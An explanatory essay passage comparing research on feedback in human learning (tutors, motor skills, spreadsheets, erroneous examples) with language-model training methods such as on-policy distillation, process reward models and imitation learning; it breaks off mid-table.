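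Anderson and colleagues used the LISP tutor to test whether explaining errors helps students more than only flagging them. Students who received explanations corrected 65% of their errors at the first try, against 38% for students who learned only that something was wrong. They also made fewer errors for each coding rule they had to apply (15% against 22%). But the two groups did not differ significantly on a quiz straight after the exercises (90% with explanations, 91% without) or on the final exam (76% and 80%). The explanations saved time but had no visible effect on what students could do later.

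In McKendree's first geometry study, as in the LISP experiment, explanations sped up students' progress but had no lasting benefit. She then rewrote the tutor's messages to fit the particular problems more closely, and in her second study the explanations also improved final achievement. The new messages filled gaps in students' underlying knowledge. Without them, some students finished the exercises with their misunderstandings intact.

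Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tutors' results to the amount of practice. LISP students worked on enough problems to reach a high level with or without explanations, so the explanations could only affect how long that took. Geometry students worked through a fixed, fairly short set of problems, so faster learning showed up as higher scores. This probably accounts for part of the difference, but it doesn't explain why McKendree's first set of messages had no lasting effect in geometry. She changed the messages between her two studies, which suggests that their content mattered too.

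Feedback can be very specific and still contain information the learner doesn't need. Shute describes three studies by Sleeman and colleagues in which human tutors either addressed the misconception behind a student's algebra mistake or ignored it and retaught the correct procedure. Both methods were better than no tutoring, and neither was better than the other. VanLehn similarly reports that human tutors taught better when researchers told them which correct ideas a student hadn't yet mastered, but not when researchers told them about the student's false beliefs.

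Students may also skip long messages. In an experiment by Kulhavy and colleagues, which Shute reviews, college students read a 2,400-word passage and answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Those who were told only whether they were right and what the correct answer was did better, relative to the time they spent on feedback, than those who also read why their choice was wrong and where to look in the passage. Training that only adjusts a model's parameters involves nothing like impatience with long messages, but a model, like a student, can lack knowledge that a correct solution could supply.

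Across education as a whole, feedback with more information does seem to go with better results. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. After they removed 35 extreme values, the average effect was 0.48. The averages for different kinds of feedback were far apart:

| Kind of feedback | Number of effects | Mean effect |
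|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 |
| Corrective: right or wrong, usually with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information: corrective feedback plus help with self-regulation | 42 | 0.99 |

Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains. However, besides a more detailed explanation of the task, their top category includes information that helps students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation, and any of these could have produced part of the gain. The categories also come from different studies, so ranking them has the same weakness as ranking tutors by their separate comparisons with no tutoring. The researchers assigned studies to categories based on their abstracts. They also found signs that studies with small or negative effects were less likely to be published in journals, where effects averaged 0.49,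 compared with 0.36 in dissertations.

The result still counts against any general claim that specific feedback harms learning. If such feedback does any harm, it should appear when the learner has to do a changed task without the feedback.

### What learners stop doing when feedback is specific

Shute describes an experiment on verbal analogies in which Phye and Sanders gave some students general advice and others more specific feedback, the correct answer. The students who were told the answers did clearly better on a retention test of what they had practised, but the two groups did not differ significantly on a transfer task.

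Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx (2004), in *Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning*, proposed that detailed directions reduce a learner's need to try things out, which is how people learn to cope once the directions stop. In their experiment, people practised a management simulation with feedback of varying specificity, then did the task later and in a modified form. More specific feedback improved performance during practice, but the advantage didn't last after the delay or carry over to the modified task. People who received more specific feedback also explored less during practice.

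The people with specific feedback hadn't necessarily learned less overall. Goodman and colleagues suggest that the groups may have learned in different but equally beneficial ways, one by following good directions and the other by trying things and seeing what happened. How much people gained from a given level of specificity also depended on how they explored.

In a second experiment, described in *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning*, Goodman and Wood (2004) separately tested how well people had learned to respond to good and to poor performance in the simulation. More specific feedback made them better at handling good performance and worse at handling poor performance. Averaging the two results would have hidden most of this. Part of the benefit arose because the feedback affected which situations people met during practice, and so which ones they could learn to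 handle.

An apprentice cook might have the same problem if her instructor always tells her to lower the heat before the sauce splits. She makes a good sauce every time but never has to rescue a split one, so she may not know how when she first cooks alone.

In *Feedback specificity, information processing, and transfer of training*, Goodman, Wood and Chen (2011) asked 48 trainees to think aloud as they ran a simulated furniture factory. Trainees who received more specific feedback did less explicit reasoning about the task and encountered fewer of its difficult conditions. How well trainees did on the transfer test depended on the combination of how much they reasoned and which conditions they had encountered.

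These experiments are better evidence of lost exploration than a low transfer score would be, because the researchers measured what people did during practice. However, the third is fairly small for testing a theory in which several causes interact, and all of them use a task in which the learner makes repeated decisions and deals with the consequences. In a mathematics exercise, a student can follow a correct solution from start to finish without making any mistakes that need fixing. Specific feedback might do less harm on such exercises, and the LISP experiment, which found no reliable difference on later tests, is consistent with that.

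### A teacher model that judges every token

On-policy distillation, a method of training language models, gives feedback that is almost as fine-grained and specific as possible. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. Ordinarily the student learns from solutions that the teacher wrote, so it gets no guidance about positions the teacher would never have reached, including those that follow the student's own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution instead. At each token, the teacher calculates its own probabilities for what could come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

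The usual measure of disagreement at one position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v, q(v) is the teacher's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. The disagreement is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose the student in the fence problem has written that there are 5 gaps and is about to give the number of posts. The student gives "5" a probability of 0.7 and "6" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The disagreement is 0.7 × ln 7 + 0.3 × ln(1/3), or about 1.03. A process reward model would return a single score for the whole line, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show which token to write instead.

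Now suppose the student is choosing between "so" and "therefore", with the same two sets of probabilities. The disagreement is again 1.03, though either word would do. The method penalises any departure from the teacher, whether or not it affects the solution.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Yang, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to correct this. In their example, a student model was working on a triangle with two sides of length 5 and a base of 8. At one point it raised the possibility that the sides were 5, 8 and 8, which made a right answer less likely. The average disagreement was only 0.049 in that passage, but 0.075 when the student returned to the correct triangle and finished the problem, so the feedback pushed harder against the recovery than against the mistake.

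Their method filters the teacher's feedback by checking whether each passage made progress:

1. It divides the student's solution into passages at words that signal a rethink, such as "wait".
2. It measures each passage's progress by the change in the chance of a right answer, which it estimates from eight completions at the end of each passage except the last.
3. It merges neighbouring passages that moved in the same direction, because eight completions give only a rough estimate.
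4. It ranks the passages by progress and by disagreement with the teacher. If a passage made more progress than another but also drew a larger penalty, the rankings conflict.
5. It drops the teacher's feedback on the passages with the worst conflicts, up to 30% of them.

Progress is used only to decide which feedback to drop, never as a reward itself. Yang and colleagues tried this on three sets of competition mathematics problems, with a student and a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters each. Each model attempted every problem four times.

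| Model | Average accuracy | Problems with at least one right answer in four |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.67% | 46.10% |
| Student after plain on-policy distillation | 32.55% | 47.37% |
| Student after filtered distillation | 35.06% | 51.83% |
| Teacher | 41.92% | 56.18% |

So the student did better with less feedback, provided that the researchers removed the right part. But the evidence for the filter is weaker than the averages make it look. Its whole advantage in average accuracy comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which contain 30 problems each. In 240 attempts at these problems, filtered distillation produced nine more right answers than plain distillation. On the third set, OlympiadBench, both had an accuracy of 46.86%.

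The results also depended heavily on the settings. When Yang and colleagues let the filter drop half of the passages, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 19.17%, below the 22.50% the student scored before training. Without the merging step, it fell to 17.5%. Most of the teacher's feedback was evidently useful, and filtering it crudely was worse than not filtering it at all.

A second pair of models gave a smaller gain in average accuracy, from 34.61% to 35.04%. Every student model saw its training problems only once. As with the geometry tutor, we can't tell from a fixed amount of practice whether the feedback teaches faster or would make the model perform better in the end. Training each version until it stopped improving would help to answer that.

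### Measuring lost exploration in students and models

Feedback of this kind could make a model less varied, for a mathematical reason. Suppose two methods, A and B, both solve a problem, and a single token determines which one is used. If the teacher uses each method half the time and the student uses only A, the disagreement is 0.69. If the student uses each half the time but the teacher uses B only 1% of the time, the disagreement is 1.61. Dropping one of the teacher's methods therefore produces less disagreement than keeping a method the teacher rarely uses. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that teacher models can rate a plausible wrong solution above a correct one that takes another route.

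If a model keeps its average accuracy but solves fewer different problems in four attempts, its attempts have probably become more alike. In their results, the first student showed this pattern on AIME 2025. Plain distillation barely changed its right answers, from 28 to 27 out of 120 attempts, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 11 to 9. With filtering, it still solved 11. However, plain distillation raised the number from 13 to 15 on AIME 2024, and the student in the second pair of models improved on this measure on both AIME sets. These small tests don't show that token feedback generally narrows what a model can solve.

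Another method in the same comparison was meant to preserve variety. Where the teacher was unsure, it penalized the student for leaving out tokens the teacher considered plausible. It solved 64.56% of OlympiadBench problems at least once, compared with 62.10% for plain distillation, but did worse than the untrained student on both AIME sets. Yang and colleagues suspect that the method led to longer reasoning, which ran into the length limit. Variety may hurt a model more when it has little room to recover from a bad start.

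Counting solved problems is also an indirect measure of exploration, because four right answers count the same whether the model used one method or four. Goodman and colleagues came closer to measuring the proposed cause by recording what trainees tried and which conditions they met while learning. Developers can do the equivalent more easily than psychologists can, since they can save every attempt a model makes in training. They could then count the different methods the model used and how often it made a mistake and recovered.

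The part of the human explanation that concerns explicit reasoning is harder to apply to language models. A trainee who follows detailed directions may stop thinking about why they work. A model has no such effort to save, because the training algorithm adjusts it after every attempt, whether or not it has written out any reasoning about the feedback. Encountering fewer difficulties could still affect a model. In on-policy distillation, the student model encounters many difficulties at first, because it writes its own attempts and makes its own mistakes, but these difficulties should become rarer as it becomes more like the teacher.

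Researchers could test this by adapting Goodman and Wood's second experiment. They could train one model with scores for its steps and another with a teacher's judgement of every token, until both solve ordinary problems equally well. They could then give both models half-finished solutions, some sound and some containing an error. If losing difficult practice harms models as it seems to harm people, the model trained on token feedback should do as well as the other when the half-finished solution is sound, but worse when it contains an error.

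## Timing, frequency and what happens when feedback stops

Learners who get feedback on every attempt usually do well while it lasts, but according to the guidance hypothesis, it leaves them worse off once it stops. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed this in 1984 for motor skills, such as timing an arm movement exactly. The hypothesis became a standard textbook principle, and researchers have since looked for the same effect in programming.

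*More Feedback Is Better than Less* (Fujii, Lulic and Chen, 2016) sets out the reasoning. Learners who get constant feedback come to rely on it and neglect the task's own cues, such as how their arm feels as it moves. Attempts without feedback make them attend to those cues. Constant feedback also leads people to correct movements that were already close enough, so their movements never become consistent.

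A student whose program colours every line red or green could fall into the same habit. The task has its own cues, such as the six posts that a quick sketch of the fence would show, but the student doesn't need to look for them while the colours are there.

### The arm-movement experiment

The classic evidence is a 1989 experiment by Schmidt, Young and colleagues, which Schmidt and Bjork (1992) describe in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*. People learned an arm movement with two changes of direction and tried to finish it as close as possible to a set time. They saw a graph of their timing errors after every attempt, every 5 attempts or every 15.

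During practice, the people who saw the graph after every attempt were the most accurate, and errors generally increased with the number of attempts between graphs. Two days later, when everyone repeated the movement without feedback, the ranking was reversed, and the people who had seen a graph only after every 15 attempts did best.

The graph shown after 15 attempts included all 15 errors, so every group eventually got the same information. People who waited longer had trouble matching points on the graph to movements they had made several minutes earlier, and they made most of their attempts with only their own sense of how the last one had gone.

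Winstein and Schmidt (1990) gave one group feedback on every attempt and another group feedback on half of its attempts, often at first and then less and less. The groups performed about equally well in practice, but the second group did better afterwards, and its lead was larger after two days than after ten minutes. It did better even on a test with feedback on every attempt, where the first group should have had the advantage if people simply performed best under the conditions they had practised in.

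Schmidt and Bjork conclude that practice works when it exercises the mental processes that the later test requires. Someone who has to perform without feedback needs to judge their own movements, and constant feedback gives them no reason to practise this.

### Immediate and delayed feedback in programming

*The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback* (Schooler and Anderson, 1990) looked for the same effect in students learning LISP. In three experiments, students combined a few functions into short expressions. The tutor responded either as soon as a student entered a wrong function or only after the student completed the expression, so the delay was short. The next day, students solved new problems without the tutor's feedback.

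All the students worked on each practice problem until they solved it. This avoids a weakness of Corbett and Anderson's LISP experiment, in which students given only outcome feedback left a quarter of their exercises unsolved.

| Experiment | Practice time saved by immediate feedback | Test errors after immediate feedback | Test errors after delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 21 | 23 |
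| 2 | 18% | 45.3 | 22.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 34 | 18 |

In the first experiment, immediate feedback saved time with no visible drawback. But the program gave students in the delayed group little chance to find their own mistakes, because it responded as soon as an expression was complete. Changes were also tedious, because deleting a function in the editor deleted everything inside it. Students in the delayed group corrected only 7% of their errors before the tutor stepped in.

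For the second experiment, Schooler and Anderson improved the editor and had the tutor wait until the student pressed return. Students in the delayed group now caught 37% of their errors during practice. On the test, they made half as many errors as the immediate group and took about two-thirds as long. The third experiment used both versions of the program, and students given delayed feedback did better with both, so the editor alone can't explain the difference.

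One student's remarks show how immediate feedback might do harm. He wanted the second item of a list and had worked out that he needed the functions "tail" and "head", but he entered them in the wrong order. The tutor told him to use "head" first. He did so without knowing why, and then didn't think of "tail", although it had been part of his plan. When the tutor asked for "tail", he typed that too, saying he had no idea where the computer was going. He didn't stop to work out why the expression was right until it was nearly complete. He later solved similar problems without error.

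Schooler and Anderson suggest that reading the feedback pushed the plan out of the student's working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. He could also have finished the problem without stopping to think about it. In basic reinforcement learning, feedback can't interrupt a plan because the algorithm adjusts the model only after an attempt. It could do so in a system that inserts comments into the text while the model is still writing.

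Lee (1992) reported a related pattern with a program that taught genetics. Immediate feedback got students through the practice problems faster, but students with delayed feedback did better on a task that differed from the practice.

These results are striking, but the samples were small. The second and third LISP experiments had 32 students each, and the third divided them among eight combinations of training and test. Corbett and Anderson's students also scored about as well with immediate feedback as with feedback on demand. Smith and Kimball (2010) counted 39 studies of how feedback timing affects long-term retention. Delayed feedback did significantly better in 16, immediate feedback in 12, and neither in 11, so timing alone can't be what matters most.

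### How well the guidance hypothesis has held up

Researchers have tested the hypothesis most often on motor skills, where the evidence is weaker than the textbooks suggest. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. Giving feedback less often had no significant effect during practice, soon afterwards or at a delayed test. The hypothesis predicts that the effect should change between practice and the delayed test, but the change was not significant.

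This doesn't prove that the effect is zero. McKay and colleagues found signs that the studies were severely underpowered, with too few participants to detect an effect of realistic size. The results also varied widely between studies, and none of the explanations the team tested accounted for the variation.

A separate preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, estimates the size of the effect. It found 74 suitable articles, but most lacked the necessary data, which left 37 studies with 1,145 participants. The estimated benefit of reduced feedback was 0.06 standard deviations on an immediate test and 0.21 on a delayed one. The larger benefit on the delayed test fits the hypothesis, but a difference at least this large between the two tests would appear 47% of the time even if the delay had no effect.

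An effect of 0.21 would move an average learner to about the 58th percentile of the group that got feedback every time. An experiment would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, but these studies averaged 31 people in total. At that size, only a much larger effect would be statistically significant, so the significant results probably overestimate the effect.

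Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) had already found the reversal only with particular laboratory tasks, after extensive practice, and when people were learning to adjust something like the speed of a movement. They concluded that it isn't general and drew a more modest lesson, that teachers don't need to comment on every attempt.

Newer experiments haven't settled the matter. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (2024), Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues had 60 young adults balance on a seesaw. Depending on their group, a screen showed them how far they were from level on all, two-thirds, a third or none of their practice attempts. Only the two-thirds group was significantly steadier than before practice, both straight afterward and a day later. The group that got feedback on every attempt got worse overnight.

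Marco-Ahulló and colleagues conclude that their results support the guidance hypothesis. One group improved significantly and another didn't, but the difference between the two groups wasn't significant. No group did better than the others on a seesaw that tipped sideways instead of forwards and backwards. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to detect an effect of 1.3 standard deviations, about six times the average effect of 0.21.

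Fujii and colleagues found the opposite. They asked 20 blindfolded adults to reach for a target with an unusual combination of shoulder and elbow movements, something like a hook punch. A tone grew louder as the movement departed from the intended pattern. People who heard it on every attempt made smaller errors than people who heard it on every other attempt, both straight after practice and the next day, when there was no tone. This may be because the task itself offered fewer cues that feedback could keep people from using. They could feel where their arm was, but a computer had designed the pattern, and they could learn it only from the tone.

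In a golf experiment, *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning*, putting practice with less feedback made almost no difference.

Feedback can also help during practice but not afterwards. In *Divergent effects of pitch feedback on online and offline motor sequence learning*, people practised a sequence of movements with tones. Those whose tones matched the movements improved more during practice, but did about as well as the others on a later test without matching tones. *Real-time visual feedback on dynamic postural stability modulates performance and strategy* compared several kinds of feedback on balance. Only feedback on how fast the trunk was turning left an improvement five minutes after it stopped. Learners in these studies gained little that lasted, but they did no worse than people who never had the feedback.

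The evidence therefore supports part of the textbook claim, that performance with feedback is a poor guide to performance without it. Less frequent feedback may also improve learning slightly, but nobody has shown this reliably. In motor learning, feedback on every attempt seems to be unnecessary more often than harmful. The LISP results suggest greater harm in problem-solving, but confirming this would take a much bigger experiment.

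### A mathematics assistant that students then lost

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the largest experiment on taking help away, which involved nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment compared three ways of practising mathematics. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some could also use GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT, and some could also use GPT Tutor, a version designed to protect learning. Both programs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

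In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without help. The scores below adjust for students' earlier grades and other differences between classes.

| Practice with | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base as well | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor as well | 65% | 32% |

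GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and then lowered exam scores by 17%, compared with students who never had it. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes evidence that students were copying. Their most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time. Students did worse on practice problems where GPT Base tended to use faulty logic, but they did no worse on the matching exam problems than GPT Base users did on other exam problems. If they had studied the faulty solutions, some of the errors should have reappeared in the exam. GPT Base's arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to spot, lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors.

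The experiment doesn't show that feedback on steps harms learning, because GPT Base supplied complete solutions. GPT Tutor came closer to process feedback. It was instructed to ask for the student's working, point out and explain any wrong step, and give hints without revealing the full solution. But the hints could include the next step, so these students got help as well as feedback. The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment also can't show what happens after days without the assistant.

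Students misjudged how the tools had affected them. GPT Base users didn't think they had learned less, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done better in the exam than they had. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking they would learn from.

### Staying on the expert's path

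Researchers also commonly train machines to copy an expert, and they have worked out mathematically what can happen when the machine then acts without the expert. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a skilled driver, which mostly show the road from the middle of the lane. When the program drives alone and drifts towards the edge, it may steer badly and drift further, because its training hardly covered the view from there.

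Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the learner's chance of a mistake at each step, measured in situations that the expert gets into. The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point is at most εT. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong, and there are at most T of those. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

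εT × T = εT²

With a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps, the upper limit is 100 mistakes, the same as getting every step wrong. The true figure is lower because the first mistake usually comes partway through. A learner that gets every step wrong after its first mistake would average about 37 mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

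1. The learner trains on the expert's recordings.
2. It attempts the task itself.
3. The expert labels every situation the learner got into with the right choice.
4. The researchers add these labels to the training data, train the learner again and repeat.

If the learner's chance of a mistake is ε in the situations it creates itself, the limit falls to

u × εT

Here u is the recovery factor, the largest number of steps that one mistake can spoil if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake spoils only its own step, u is 1, and the limit in the example is 1 mistake instead of 100. If recovery takes five steps, the limit is 5. If nobody can repair the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Reaching a 1% error rate may also take much more training in the learner's own situations, which are messier than the expert's.

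Ross and colleagues tried this in a kart-racing game. Recording more of the expert's laps didn't help the program that only copied, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying doesn't always have this problem. They studied copying with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to train language models on text. Under certain conditions, the number of expert examples the learner needs doesn't grow with the length of the task. One condition is that the total reward stays within a fixed range, as when a right solution earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Error in long solutions can therefore grow as fast as the εT² bound allows, but it doesn't always.

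This mechanism could operate in a language model, since it involves neither attention nor motivation. It could also explain the LISP results. The tutor that gave immediate feedback stopped students at each wrong function, so they seldom saw what a mistake led to, while students with delayed feedback had to deal with the consequences. The mechanism can't explain the arm-movement experiment, in which everyone completed their own inaccurate movements before seeing any feedback.

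The mathematics also gives no reason to make feedback less frequent. In DAgger, the expert judges every step the learner takes. The learner benefits because it chooses its own path, mistakes included, and the expert doesn't steer it back. For a developer, it therefore matters more whose attempts the model trains on than how many steps get a score.

Uesato and colleagues' method comes close to keeping the model on the expert's path. Their PRM picked each step before the model continued, so the solutions the model trained on would have contained few mistakes and few recoveries. In GRPO and on-policy distillation, the model finishes its attempts, including any mistakes, before the algorithm updates it.

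### Language models on unfamiliar tasks

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce solutions it is shown, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it trains on its own attempts. In one task, a model had to navigate city streets from written directions. It gave its moves as compass points during training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

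The model's accuracy on the changed task was 80.8% before further training with either method. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while further supervised training reduced it to 1.3%. In a separate card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Test accuracy rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with further supervised training.

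This fits the theory, but the two methods differ in other ways besides whose path the model follows. Supervised training pushes the model towards particular words, while reinforcement learning rewards any attempt that works. Chu and colleagues also began with some supervised training in both cases, because otherwise the model's answers were too disorganised for reinforcement learning to improve.

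In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trace much of the failure to training on identically worded instructions, which supervised models kept following when the rules changed. When the researchers varied the instructions and included written reasoning in the solutions, supervised training did as well as reinforcement learning or better in both the card game and a box-pushing puzzle. Expert solutions can evidently teach a model to cope with changed tasks if they are varied enough.

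*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Huan, Li and colleagues, tested transfer to tasks less like the training. They trained two copies of one model on mathematics alone, one on a stronger model's solutions and the other with rewards for its own correct answers. The rewarded copy also improved at other kinds of reasoning and kept its general abilities. The copy trained on the stronger model's solutions got somewhat worse at tasks that didn't involve reasoning.

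The reinforcement learning in this mathematics experiment rewarded final answers, so the result supports training on a model's own attempts but doesn't show what step feedback adds. A direct test would use the same PRM to correct each of one model's steps before that model went on, and to score another model's steps only after it had finished. Both models would then work alone on unfamiliar problems. This would be close to a language-model version of Schooler and Anderson's experiment.

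### When the feedback never stops

Such a test works only if the PRM is off while the models take it. Developers use PRMs in two ways. During training, the scores change the policy, which then has to work without them. When the system answers a question, a PRM can also choose among several attempts, which improves the answer the user sees but does not change the policy.

Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model (PRM) only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Without the PRM, their system would therefore immediately lose its 11.6-point lead over a majority vote on recent science and mathematics questions.

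Uesato and colleagues used process reward models (PRMs) both to choose among the policy's answers and to train the policy. Choosing seems to have accounted for most of the improvement, since nearly nine-tenths of the total drop in wrong answers came from replacing the majority vote with a PRM, before the policy had learned anything from step scores. These figures don't show how the trained policy would have performed once the PRM was removed.

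Palandye and colleagues tested their models without step scores, so the ten-point lead of the model trained on process reward reflects what that model learned, if the lead holds up when others repeat the training.

Permanent feedback can be sensible. A company that always runs a PRM alongside its model may not mind that the model would do worse alone, just as a writer who always has a spelling checker may not mind spelling badly. But the company has to pay for many attempts at each question, and its answers depend on how well the PRM judges problems that neither model was trained on.

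## Learning to find and correct one's own errors

Students who are told about each mistake immediately don't have to find their own errors. Schooler and Anderson's LISP results suggest that this is a drawback, and the obvious remedy is to delay the feedback. Mathan and Koedinger argued in 2005 that designers should first decide what kind of performance they want, instead of debating when to give feedback.

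If a tutor's designers want to produce an expert who makes no errors, the tutor should respond to the first wrong entry. They may instead want to produce what Mathan and Koedinger call an intelligent novice, someone who makes reasonable errors but notices and repairs them. The tutor should then let a reasonable error stand for a while, and help when the student has to deal with its consequences. The timing is the same as in delayed feedback, but this tutor also coaches the student in finding and fixing the error. A tutor that only delays its feedback leaves the student to find the error alone.

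### Two tutors for one spreadsheet formula

Mathan and Koedinger built a tutor of each kind for Excel. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, in *In Vivo Experiments on Whether Supporting Metacognition in Intelligent Tutoring Systems Yields Robust Learning*, describe how the two differed. (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, which includes checking one's work.)

In one task, cell B2 contains an hourly wage, and A3, A4 and A5 contain different numbers of hours. The student has to write a formula in B3 for the earnings, then copy it into B4 and B5. Suppose the wage is $10, and A3 and A4 contain 20 and 30 hours. The natural formula, =A3*B2, correctly gives $200 in B3. But when Excel copies a formula down a row, it also moves the references down a row. The formula in B4 becomes =A4*B3, which multiplies 30 by the $200 in B3 and gives $6,000 instead of $300. Writing B$2 instead of B2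 prevents this, because the dollar sign keeps the reference on row 2.

With the expert tutor, the task goes like this:

1. The student types =A3*B2 into B3.
2. The tutor treats the missing dollar sign as an error and offers hints.
3. The student corrects the formula and copies it.

With the intelligent-novice tutor, the student gets further before any help arrives:

1. The student types =A3*B2 into B3, and the tutor lets it pass.
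2. The student copies the formula, and $6,000 appears in B4.
3. The tutor offers hints about what went wrong in the copy and why a dollar sign would prevent it.
4. The student repairs the original formula and copies it again.

Mathan and Koedinger assigned temporary office workers to the two tutors at random and gave them nearly three hours of instruction. The intelligent-novice group did better on every measure, including these two:

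| Test | Intelligent-novice tutor | Expert tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems like those in practice, straight afterwards | 88% | 79% |
| Transfer problems, after a delay | 74% | 60% |

The advantage appeared early in practice, whereas advocates of delayed feedback would expect it to hurt at first and help later. To Koedinger and colleagues, this suggests that the hints improved students' first understanding of how references work. They suspect that delay without the coaching would not have helped. That is plausible, but the two tutors differed in both the timing and the content of their hints, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

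The study also can't show that anyone became better at catching errors in general, because the researchers measured what people knew about spreadsheets, not how they checked their work. They think people gained by reasoning about why a formula was wrong, not by acquiring a general skill of detecting and fixing mistakes. They add that errors were fairly easy to notice in this task. Pay of $6,000 for 30 hours at $10 an hour is obviously wrong, whereas the wrong answer "5 posts" in the fence problem looks reasonable until someone draws the fence.

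Another of the group's experiments supports the idea that explanation is what matters. High-school students using a geometry tutor had to name the theorem behind each step, and the tutor checked both the name and the step. This took time, so they worked through only half as many steps as students who just solved problems. They still did equally well on ordinary test problems, and better on problems that didn't give enough information for an answer, which students often get wrong by assuming that two angles are equal because they look equal. In a different version, students were asked to write explanations in their own words but got no feedback on them, and most ignored the request.

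### Studying somebody else's mistakes

If reasoning about errors is the useful part, students might not need to make the errors themselves. A teacher could hand out the fence solution with "5 posts" in it and ask what is wrong. Some teachers worry that this will only teach students the mistake.

*A Framework for Learning from Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effects from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving. Erroneous examples had a statistically significant but small average advantage of 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 55th percentile of the comparison group.

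The effect was larger when students also had to explain the error or read an explanation of it. So exposure to mistakes doesn't seem to harm students on average, but it doesn't help them much by itself. The spreadsheet group had both the mistake and a guided explanation, and the explanation may have contributed as much to its lead as the mistake did.

### How step labels treat a repaired mistake

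Developers of language models face Mathan and Koedinger's choice when they label steps. Suppose a model writes this about the fence:

1. 20 ÷ 4 = 5, so there are 5 gaps.
2. That means 5 posts.
3. But there is a post at both ends, so it needs 6.
4. 6 × 7 = 42, so the posts cost £42.

Line 2 is wrong and line 3 repairs it. Four labelling rules now in use would mark the solution differently:

| Line | Stop at the first error | Keep counting the error | Judge by later success | Credit the repair |
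|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | no label | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | no label | wrong | right | right |

Lightman and colleagues used the first rule. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) also uses it, on the grounds that it is hard to define what makes a step correct after an earlier error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a similar reason. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows the second rule. Each label applies to the whole solution so far, so an error at line 2 still counts at line 4.

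Both rules suit models that rarely return to earlier steps. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that in failed solutions from a lightly trained model, early errors typically carried through to the end. Failed solutions would tend to show this pattern anyway, because a model that repaired its error would probably have reached the right answer.

The third rule labels a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer, so "5 posts" gets a good label if the model usually repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes using a language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly revised or rejected the step. Continuations that did are counted as failures when the step is labelled. Suppose six of eight continuations from "5 posts" reach £42, five by repairing the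 line and one by miscalculating five sevens, as the original student did. The correction reduces the successes from six to one. It misses the last one because the two errors cancelled without any revision.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed the fourth rule for models that write long solutions and often change course. Under this rule, a step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, but a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as right.

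They first tested whether existing process reward models (PRMs) penalise solutions that make an error and then correct it. They collected solutions with right answers, some without errors and some with corrected errors, and measured how often three published PRMs accepted each kind as correct.

| PRM | Error-free solutions accepted | Repaired solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
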